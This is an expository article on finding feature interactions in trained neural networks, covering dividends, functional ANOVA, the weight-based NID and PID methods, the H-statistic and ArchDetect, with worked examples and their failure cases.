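# Distilling feature interactions from trained neural networks into compact, readable models

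## What a feature interaction is

A feature interaction is a set of inputs to a model whose joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, in a program that scores film reviews as positive or negative, "good" raises the score and "not" alone does little, yet "not good" lowers it, so adding up a fixed number of points for each word cannot reproduce the program's scores. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the idea to the crop experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in 1843, which covered every combination of treatments, and to the two-way analysis of variance that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1925.

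A neural network learns interactions from data without anyone listing them in advance. This helps it predict well, but the interactions are hard to find among its very large number of weights. Researchers have developed methods that recover them from a trained network and use them to build a much smaller model, often a few curves and two-input surfaces, sometimes a formula. Hospitals need to check, correct and trust a model before they use it on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) argues that this sometimes limits how accurate a model they can use. A compact model that keeps the network's important interactions might be readable to a doctor without losing much of the accuracy.

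### The non-additive definition

Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, looked for interactions as failures of additivity, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Take a function $f$ of $p$ inputs and a set $I$ of two or more of them. The set $I$ is an interaction of $f$ if there is no way to write

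$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where each $f_i$ may depend on any of the inputs except $x_i$. For a pair, this means that $f$ does not split into one function that ignores $x_1$ plus another that ignores $x_2$. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it, so a pairwise interaction has order 2. A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one input alone. In $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2$ the first two terms are main effects and the product is a pairwise interaction.

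An interaction can take forms other than a product. Tsang and his co-authors give the example $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, which has a pairwise interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an interaction of order 3 among $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not interact because no term contains both.

A single hidden unit can create an interaction. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and each input is 0 or 1. The value inside the ReLU is −1 when both inputs are 0, 0 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1, so the unit outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the logical AND of the two inputs, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mathematical Models of Computation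 in Superposition*. No sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ can produce it, because the outputs of such a sum at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). For AND, these totals are 1 and 0.

For $k$ inputs, subtracting $k-1$ instead of 1 makes the unit output 1 only when all $k$ inputs are 1, which is an interaction of order $k$. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) first learn a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates and then compile each gate into a small group of ReLU units, so they know in advance what each group computes.

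The nonlinearity creates the interaction. Without the ReLU, the unit computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is a plain sum. The weighted sum at a network's final output adds no interactions either, so inputs that interact must affect the same hidden unit somewhere before it. The interaction also depends on the range of the inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ only take values between 0.5 and 1, the sum inside the AND unit never goes below zero, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the inputs don't interact.

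### Masked outputs and baselines

By the definition, features either interact or they don't, and in a trained network they nearly always do, because hardly any weight is exactly zero. So researchers score how strong an interaction is, and many of the scores are based on removing some inputs and measuring how the output changes.

A network needs a number for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another, called the baseline. Given an input $x$ and a set $S$ of features to keep, the masked output $v(S)$ is the network's output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest are set to their baselines.

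*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three choices of baseline. The simplest replaces the inputs outside $S$, written $\bar S$, with a fixed value $b$, such as zero or the average over the data, giving $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. The second draws the missing values from the data without regard to the inputs that stay, and averages the outputs, giving $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The third does the same but draws only from cases that match the inputs that stay, giving $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

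Each method has a drawback. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a fixed baseline can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, on which a network may behave erratically. Independent draws have the same problem. For example, keeping "three children" and drawing a new age may produce a four-year-old parent. Matching draws avoid this, but the score then reflects correlations in the data as well as what the network computes. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ is 0, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every case. If we keep only $x_2 = 1$, the masked output with independent draws is 0, which is right for an input that the network ignores, but with matching draws it is 1, because $x_1$ is always 1 when $x_2$ is.

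*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) therefore labels independent draws "true to the model" and matching draws "true to the data." Independent draws seem better for studying what a network computes, despite the strange inputs they produce. Jumelet and Zuidema also report a causal argument for independent draws, that removing an input should break its tie to the others. The two kinds of draw agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and Sarpong and Commey want every study to state which kind it used.

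### Dividends

Masked outputs mix everything together: $v(\{1,2\})$ contains whatever $x_1$ does alone, whatever $x_2$ does alone, and whatever they do jointly. The dividend isolates the joint part. It is the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for, and game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend or Möbius coefficient. The formula is an alternating sum over all subsets $T$ of $S$:

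$$d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Suppose the masked output is 0 with no inputs kept, 2 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$, and 5 with both. The dividend is 2 − 0 = 2 for $x_1$, 0 − 0 = 0 for $x_2$, and 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 3 for the pair. So 2 of the final output of 5 comes from $x_1$ alone, and the other 3 arises only when both inputs are kept.

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) read each dividend as an AND rule. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that contribution. They prove that, for an input with $n$ parts, the dividends of all subsets of $S$ add up to exactly $v(S)$, for each of the $2^n$ possible sets $S$. They present this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the network, but the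 guarantee is limited because the formula turns $2^n$ masked outputs into $2^n$ dividends and would do so for any function. The more substantial claim is that a few of the dividends are large and the rest are close to zero, which only experiments can settle.

Dividends also depend on the baseline. For example, let $f = x_1x_2$ and let the input be (3, 4). With a baseline of 0 for each input, both main effects are 0 and the pair gets the full output of 12. With a baseline of 1 for each input, the output when both are at baseline is 1, the main effects are 2 and 3, and the pair gets 6. If the baseline of $x_1$ is 3, its actual value, the pair gets 0, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in $f$. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the general rule that, with baseline $b$, the interaction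 term of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$ and the remainder goes into the main effects and the constant.

### Why the two definitions disagree

Under the non-additive definition, every subset of two or more inputs from an interaction also interacts. To see why for three inputs, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not interact, so that $f$ is the sum of a function that does not use $x_1$ and a function that does not use $x_2$. Adding the zero function, which does not use $x_3$, makes $f$ a sum of three functions that each omit a different one of the three inputs, so $\{1,2,3\}$ is not an interaction either.

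A triple can have a nonzero dividend, however, even when all its pairs have a dividend of 0. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1,1,1) with a baseline of zero, the masked output is 0 unless all three inputs are kept, so each pair has a dividend of 0 and the triple has a dividend of 1. Under the non-additive definition, the three pairs interact as well. The results differ because the dividend of $\{1,2\}$ uses only masked outputs in which $x_3$ is at its baseline of 0, which makes the product 0, while the non-additive definition covers every value that $x_3$ can take. If $x_3$ is kept throughout the alternating sum, the pair scores $v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\}) + v(\{3\}) = 1$. (Shapley-type indices average over such choices of which other inputs to keep.) With a baseline of one half, each pair has a dividend of 1/8, the same as the triple.

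A search that first finds interacting pairs and then tries to extend them to triples is safe under the non-additive definition, provided it finds the pairs reliably. If it relies on dividends instead, it can miss a strong triple.

### From one input to the whole function

A dividend is a local score: it belongs to one input, one review or one patient. A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, connects the two. It splits the entire function into a constant, main effects and interaction terms:

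$$F(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S).$$

The term $f_S$ for a set $S$ is the average of $F$ over the features outside $S$, minus the terms of all the smaller subsets of $S$. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, at any given input, $f_S$ equals the dividend of $S$, as long as the masked outputs use the same averaging.

For the AND unit, with the four possible inputs equally likely, the constant is 1/4 and the remaining terms come out as follows.

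| Inputs | Output | Constant plus main effects | Pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The pairwise term averages to zero over the four inputs, so a global score must use its size, not its sign. The usual measure is its variance, here 1/16. Each main effect also has a variance of 1/16, and because the inputs are independent, the three variances add up to the output variance of 3/16. The interaction therefore accounts for a third of the output variance. With a fixed baseline of zero, the main effects of the same unit at (1,1) are 0 and the interaction is 1, the full output. When the inputs are not independent, the variances no longer add up in this way, and the terms themselves depend on how the data are distributed.

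### Compact models, teachers and students

Functional ANOVA is exact because it keeps a term for every subset, and the number of subsets is $2^p$. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs but 1,048,576 subsets. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and more than $10^{30}$ subsets. An additive model with interactions keeps only a few of them:

$$\hat F(x) = b + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a short list of single inputs and small groups. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives this general form and takes the size of the largest group as the order of the model. In the version by Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, the list contains single inputs and a small number of pairs. That is about as far as a reader can follow by eye, since a one-input term is a curve on a page, a pair is a surface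 or heat map, and a triple already needs a stack of them.

When such a model is derived from a trained network, the network is called the teacher and the simpler model the student. There are two ways to make the student. Refitting takes only the list of interactions from the teacher and fits the student to the original data labels, as Tsang and colleagues do with their top-ranked interactions. Copying fits the student to the teacher's outputs. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) discards the labels and minimises the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's. If the teacher has learned something false about the data, a good copy should contain the same mistake. Refitting does not train the student to reproduce that mistake, and the student may well predict better than the teacher, but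 its curves are evidence about the data more than about the network.

The usual measure of how well a student matches its teacher is the reconstruction score, the share of the variance in the teacher's outputs that the student reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(F(x) - \hat F(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(F(x) - \bar F\big)^2},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average teacher output. A perfect student scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For the AND unit, the best student without interactions is the third column of the table, and it scores 2/3. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses the complement of this quantity, the share of variance that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. For the AND unit and order 1 that would be 1/3.

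The score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was computed on. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) computes it over 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text and calls the result "faithfulness". A high value shows that an explanation predicts how the network's output changes when words are removed from that text, but not that the explanation holds for other texts.

In the stricter sense, an explanation is faithful if it is true of what the network computes. Jumelet and Zuidema contrast this with an explanation that is merely plausible to a researcher. A good reconstruction score is evidence of faithfulness but can fall well short of proof. Suppose $x_2$ is 1 in every case in a data set. A student that just outputs $x_1$ then reconstructs the AND unit's output with a score of 1 and predicts the labels equally well, but it leaves out the unit's only interaction.

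## Scoring interactions from the network's weights

The way to score interactions that takes the least computation is to inspect a trained network's weights for inputs that feed strongly into the same hidden units. Once the network is trained, this requires no masked outputs, baseline or further data. In 2017, Tsang and colleagues turned this idea into Neural Interaction Detection (NID), a method for ranking interactions in feedforward networks, where each layer of units passes its outputs only to the next layer.

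### Shared hidden units

NID relies on the fact that interacting inputs must share a hidden unit. If every unit in the last hidden layer lacks a path from at least one input in a set $I$, we can group the units that lack a path from $x_1$, then the remaining units that lack a path from $x_2$, and so on. The output is a weighted sum of all these units plus a constant, so it is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one input of $I$. By the non-additive definition, $I$ is then not an interaction.

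This narrows down very little in practice, because nearly every input reaches every unit. NID therefore measures how strong the connections are. It looks only at units in the first hidden layer, and for each one it multiplies how much the unit can affect the output by how strongly the inputs in question feed into it.

For the effect on the output, NID takes each path from the unit to the output, multiplies the absolute weights along it, and adds up the results over all paths. In matrix form, with $W^{(\ell)}$ the weights into layer $\ell$, $L$ the number of hidden layers and $w$ the weights into the output,

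$$z = |w|^\top |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|,$$

and entry $z_i$ is the influence of unit $i$. Tsang and his co-authors prove that $z_i$ is an upper bound on the gradient: a small change in the unit's output changes the network's output by at most $z_i$ times as much. A ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so each path contributes either its full product of weights to the gradient or nothing. Positive and negative paths can also cancel, which makes the true gradient smaller than the bound but never larger.

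The strength of a set $I$ at unit $i$ is the influence times the smallest absolute weight from any input in the set:

$$s_i(I) = z_i \cdot \min_{j \in I} |W^{(1)}_{ij}|.$$

### Why the minimum

A unit with weights of 5 and 0 ignores one of its two inputs, so it can't make them interact. The minimum of the weights gives the correct strength of 0, whereas the mean gives 2.5 and the maximum gives 5. Tsang and colleagues also want the strength to change little when a weight that is already large grows further, since the smaller weight limits the joint effect.

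The geometric and harmonic means also give 0 for that unit, so the authors settled the matter by experiment. They counted how many correct interactions each choice ranked above its first false one, over ten trials on ten test functions, and the minimum did best. They also fitted the best quadratic function to the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If $m$ is the smaller of the two absolute weights and $M$ the larger, the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in this fit has the size

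$$m\left(0.75 - 0.15\,\frac{m^2}{M^2}\right).$$

The bracket always lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so the minimum $m$ alone is a good approximation. However, the calculation covers only two inputs and a unit with no added constant.

### Ranking sets of every size

NID uses a greedy pass to avoid scoring every possible set of inputs. At each first-layer unit, it sorts the inputs by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on. In a network with 20 inputs, this gives 19 sets per unit. NID then adds up each set's strength over the units where that set appeared.

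Suppose unit A has weights (2.0, 1.5, 0.1) and influence 1, and unit B has weights (0.2, 1.0, 0.8) and influence 0.5.

| Set | Unit A | Unit B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | not considered | 1.5 |
| {2,3} | not considered | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

The pair {1,3} gets no score, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ are not the top two at either unit. A variant for users who only want pairs scores every pair at every unit. In this example, it gives 1.6 to {1,2}, 0.5 to {2,3} and 0.2 to {1,3}.

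A larger set can outscore the pairs within it by adding up strength from more units, even though adding an input never raises the minimum at any one unit. With three units of influence 1 and weights (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), (0.8, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8, 1.0), each pair is the strongest pair at only one unit and scores 0.9, while the triple scores 0.8 at all three, or 2.4 in total. The pairs are then redundant, since every subset of an interaction also interacts. To decide where to cut off the list, the method adds sets to an additive model until that model predicts as well as the network.

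### Keeping main effects out

A network may send the main effect of $x_4$ through a unit that also combines $x_1$ and $x_2$. NID then reports an interaction among all three, even if the data contain none. Tsang and colleagues try to prevent this during training. They add a sparsity penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights, to the training error, so training keeps a connection only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. They also give each input a small network of its own and add these networks' outputs to that of the main network. The penalty applies only to the main network, so training tends to push main effects into the one-input networks.

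### Results on ten functions

The tests of NID used ten synthetic functions of ten inputs, F1 to F10, with known interactions of various orders and forms. Networks with four hidden layers were trained on data from each function, and NID ranked all pairs of inputs. The rankings were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tests compared NID with RuleFit, which combines decision-tree rules with linear terms, and with Additive Groves, the method of Sorokina and colleagues, which compares tree models with and without a given interaction.

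| Function | RuleFit | Additive Groves | NID without one-input networks | NID with one-input networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F4 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two versions of NID have the same average, but the authors caution that F6 heavily influences the figure for the version without one-input networks. Without F6, that version still averages 0.92, but the version with one-input networks rises to 0.94. NID's lead over Additive Groves also depends on F5 and F6. Without those two functions, Additive Groves and NID with one-input networks both average 0.93. In the authors' timings, though, NID is orders of magnitude faster. It can also handle many inputs, with an AUC of 0.984 in a test with 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs.

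The one-input networks helped on F2 and F4, as intended, but hurt on F6. F6 contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, which behaves almost like a sum of separate parabolas when one of the three inputs is close to 1 or −1. For $x_{10} = 1$, for example, it is roughly $1 + \tfrac12x_8^2 + \tfrac12x_9^2$. The one-input networks can learn parabolas without penalty, and plots showed that they did. The main network then had little left to learn about these three inputs, so NID gave their pairs scores near zero.

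Those scores are wrong about the data, which contain the interaction, but they may well be right about the network, which had largely replaced the interaction with main effects. The AUC counts them as errors either way, so it measures the network's training and the scoring method together and doesn't show which one failed.

The sparsity penalty can cause the same failure by itself. In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020), Liu, Song and colleagues trained networks without one-input parts on the same ten functions, and NID scored 0.999 on F6 and 0.951 on average. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, the score on F6 fell to 0.740 and the average to 0.876. Prediction error also rose, but only to a level they still consider acceptable, so a user who checks only the predictions could easily miss the problem. The type of penalty seems to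 matter much less than its strength. When Tsang and his co-authors tried six types, each tuned separately, the average AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

### Interactions of higher order

NID is less reliable when it has to find the exact sets instead of pairs. Tsang and colleagues name functions such as $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ as a weakness. This function has three pairwise interactions and no interaction of order 3. The pairs-only variant often ranks such pairs perfectly, but the greedy pass often reports the triple {1,2,3} instead. The authors don't know whether the greedy pass fails to separate the pairs or the network itself merges them. A simple identity suggests how both could happen:

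$$x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 = \tfrac12\left[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_3^2\right].$$

A network can approximate the square of the sum of three inputs with several ReLU units that weight the inputs equally. Each unit creates a three-way interaction, but these nearly cancel when the units' outputs are combined, leaving only the pairwise interactions. NID adds up absolute values, so the cancellation doesn't lower its score for the three-way interaction.

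Another test used data with 200 inputs and planted products of two to five of them. At each order, between 60% and 91% of the sets that NID reported were correct, but it found only 19% to 30% of the planted ones. A rival method called Shooter found at least 96%, though it benefits from assuming that every interaction is a product. NID's reported sets were always subsets or supersets of one another, unlike the planted products. The greedy pass makes such nesting likely, because the top two inputs at a unit are always among the top three.

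On a data set where the task is to tell the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 features, NID reported a single interaction among all 16. That interaction could be real, but overlapping pairwise interactions might produce the same result. The difference matters to anyone who wants a readable model, because pairwise interactions, unlike a 16-way one, can be plotted.

### What the weights leave out

A high score does not prove that an interaction exists. Consider these two networks, each with two hidden units:

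$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = x_1 + x_2,$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = |x_1+x_2|.$$

The first network has no interaction between features 1 and 2, and the second has a strong one. The networks differ only in the sign of one output weight. NID discards that sign, so it gives {1,2} a score of 2 in both.

Tsang and colleagues give the first network as a counterexample, but they think such exact cancellation is very unlikely in practice. In his dissertation, *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, Tsang (2020) goes further and states that a shared unit creates an interaction with probability 1 if the nonzero weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution. This offers little reassurance, because training adjusts weights jointly, so they are not independent draws. Even partial cancellation can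 also cause a weak interaction to rank above a strong one.

The claim also fails when the input range keeps a unit above zero, as can happen with the AND unit. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 3)$ creates no interaction, and this stays true if its weights and constant change slightly. NID ignores the constant, so it gives this unit the same score as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$.

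Reading only the first layer can cause the opposite error, missing a real interaction. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. For inputs of 0 or 1, the second layer's output is the logical AND of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the interaction {1,2} scores 0 because no first-layer unit receives both inputs.

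The case for scoring interactions at the first layer is empirical. When Tsang trained a network on $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with common penalties, it tended to keep the two products in separate first-layer units and mix them in the second layer. A method that read the second layer in the same way would probably report one interaction among all four inputs. This is a good reason to prefer the first layer in networks trained like this one, but networks trained differently may not keep interactions separate there.

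### Persistence Interaction Detection

Liu and colleagues kept the idea of shared units but changed how they scored interactions. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), borrows from persistent homology, a branch of topology used to find connections that persist as a threshold changes.

PID first divides every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, so they all lie between 0 and 1. It then starts from an empty network and lowers a threshold from 1 to 0, adding each connection when the threshold reaches its weight. At each first-layer unit, a set of inputs is "born" when exactly those inputs are connected to the unit and the unit is connected to the output. It "dies" when another input joins. The set's score is the sum, over all units, of the squared difference between these two thresholds.

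For example, if a unit has scaled weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and a strong path to the output, the set {1,2} is born at 0.7 and dies at 0.2, so it scores 0.5² = 0.25. If the third weight were 0.65, the set would die at 0.65 and score only 0.0025. NID would give {1,2} the same strength in both cases, because it uses only the weakest input in the set. PID also uses the strongest input outside the set, which seems a sensible way to tell a pair from part of a triple.

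Rescaling a network's weights can change PID's score without changing the function the network computes. For example, if we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same. NID's score also stays the same, because the two changes cancel in the product. PID's score can change because PID compares weights from different layers against a single threshold.

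Liu and colleagues prove that PID is stable, meaning that a small change to the weights changes a set's score by at most a fixed multiple of that change, provided the method finds the set both before and after. They consider stability necessary for a faithful score, but a stable score can still be wrong. They also acknowledge that the process amounts to building maximum spanning trees, a standard way to connect a graph through its strongest links, and that much of the topological theory no longer applies.

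On the ten functions, PID averaged 0.957 and NID 0.951 on the same networks. This difference is much smaller than NID's drop of 0.075 under the stronger penalty. NID's average was also about 0.03 higher here than in the original study, which used the same functions and layer sizes. How the network is trained seems to matter more than the choice between the two formulas.

### What later work kept

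Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, use NID almost unchanged to improve car insurance pricing. Insurers often predict claims with a generalized linear model, a weighted sum of features passed through a fixed function, and want to know which interaction to add next. Havrylenko and Heger train a network to correct an existing model's predictions, so that it mainly learns what the model lacks, and then apply NID to the network. When a category such as region takes up several network inputs, they combine the scores for those inputs by taking the maximum, mean or minimum.

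Havrylenko and Heger don't rely on the ranking alone, because NID can give several pairs nearly equal scores and doesn't show what form an interaction takes. They fit a small model for each top pair, with the old model's predictions held fixed, and recommend the pair that improves the fit most. This seems a sensible approach, since the weights provide a shortlist with little computation and only the shortlisted pairs need to be tested on the data.

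Tsang gradually moved away from using weights. One of his later systems, GLIDER, looks for interactions that recur across many inputs to an ad-recommendation model. Tsang and colleagues write in their 2021 survey that GLIDER still used NID to detect interactions, then gave them to a new network as extra features to improve its predictions. His next method, Archipelago, can explain large text and image models without using their weights. It detects interactions by switching inputs between two values and checking whether the effect of switching them together equals the sum of their separate effects.

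## Scoring interactions from output differences and second derivatives

Archipelago's check switches two inputs separately and then together. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks whose weights are secret or too complicated to read. Most of the other scores in this section, including those based on derivatives, also measure how much one input's effect depends on the other.

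### The four-corner difference

Take two inputs, each with an actual value $x$ and a baseline $b$, and hold every other input fixed. The four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. The four-corner difference is the output with both actual values, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither:

$$\delta = f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,b_2) - f(b_1,x_2) + f(b_1,b_2).$$

For the AND unit at (1,1) with a baseline of zero, the four-corner difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This difference is the dividend of the pair when all the other inputs are at their baselines.

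If $f$ is a sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\delta$ is zero. The reverse also holds. If $\delta$ is zero, then

$$f(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,b_2) + \big[f(b_1,x_2) - f(b_1,b_2)\big],$$

which is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, the paper that introduced Archipelago, put this geometrically: three corners fix a plane, and $\delta$ is the height of the fourth corner above or below it. A zero only covers these four points, however. The function $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ has a four-corner difference of zero when each input switches between 0 and 1, but the inputs interact at values in between.

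The four-corner difference $\delta$ is also a discrete version of a second derivative. Dividing $f(x_1,x_2) - f(b_1,x_2)$ by $x_1 - b_1$ gives the average slope in $x_1$ when $x_2$ has its actual value, and the same calculation with $x_2$ at its baseline gives another slope. The difference between the two slopes, divided by $x_2 - b_2$, approximates the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, the rate at which the slope in one input changes with the other. For a smooth function, integrating this derivative over the rectangle gives exactly $\delta$. For example, the mixed derivative of $f = x_1x_2$ is 1 everywhere, so $\delta$ for the rectangle from (0,0) to (3,4) equals its area, 12.

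### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, introduced a global score, the H-statistic. It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when the inputs of interest are fixed and the remaining inputs take their values from each of the $N$ rows of the data in turn:

$$F_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_j, x_k, x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

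This is a masked output with independent draws, and $F_j$ and $F_k$ are the same thing for single inputs. After shifting all three functions so that they average zero over the data, the score is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}) - F_j(x_j^{(i)}) - F_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})^2}.$$

The numerator is the part of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects don't explain, and the denominator is the whole joint effect. For the AND unit with four equally likely inputs, $H^2$ is 1/3, the same share as in functional ANOVA.

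Averaging over the data can hide an interaction. The four-corner difference of $F_{jk}$ is the average of the four-corner differences of $f$ over the rows, so positive and negative differences can cancel. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The partial dependence of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$, so $H$ is zero for this pair, even though the two inputs interact in every row.

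The denominator can also give a negligible interaction a high score. With the same kind of inputs, let $f = 10x_3 + 0.01x_1x_2$. The pair {1,2} gets the maximum score of 1 because its joint effect is entirely an interaction, but it accounts for only about a millionth of the output's variance. The numerator alone is a better way to rank pairs when choosing terms for a compact model. Both scores take a lot of computation, since 1,000 rows require up to a million outputs for each pair.

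### ArchDetect

ArchDetect, the part of Archipelago that finds interactions, explains one input at a time. The difficulty is what to do with the features outside the pair. Each can have its actual value or its baseline, so with 40 features every pair has $2^{38}$ possible contexts, or about 275 billion. Shapley-type indices average over all of them, usually by sampling. ArchDetect uses two, the context in which all other features keep their actual values and the context in which they are all at baseline:

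$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big(\delta_{ij}(\text{others actual})^2 + \delta_{ij}(\text{others at baseline})^2\Big).$$

The general formula also divides each difference by the distances between actual and baseline values, but Tsang and colleagues set these distances to 1 for text and images. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling.

Using both contexts lets ArchDetect detect triples such as $x_1x_2x_3$, whose pairs have a dividend of 0 when the baseline is zero. In the context that keeps the third input, each pair has a four-corner difference of 1, so it scores 1/2. Random contexts rarely reveal large interactions of this kind. If a network responds only when 20 features are all present, a pair shows an effect only when the other 18 are present too, which happens in one random context out of 262,144. ArchDetect always checks that context, and it ranked every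 pair correctly on synthetic functions built from such rules.

The two contexts are enough only if no set of more than three features interacts through a mixture of actual and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the baseline is meaningless. For example, when a blank token replaces a word, the combination of "bad", "terrible", a blank and "horrible" should have no special effect on a network's output.

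A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, proposed a function for which this fails. It returns 1 if exactly five of ten features are positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that all ten are 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. ArchDetect only tests cases with 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 positive features. The output is 0 in all of them, so ArchDetect reports no interaction. The assumption rules this function out, so the example doesn't contradict the method's claims, and the reviewer was satisfied with the authors' reply. But a user can't tell from ArchDetect's output whether a network contains a similar function. The reviewer also doubted that a truly uninformative baseline is easy to find for real networks.

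The number of network outputs ArchDetect needs grows with the square of the number of features. In each context, it needs one output with nothing switched, one for each single feature and one for each pair. This comes to at most $p^2 + p + 2$ outputs for $p$ features, or 1,642 for 40 features.

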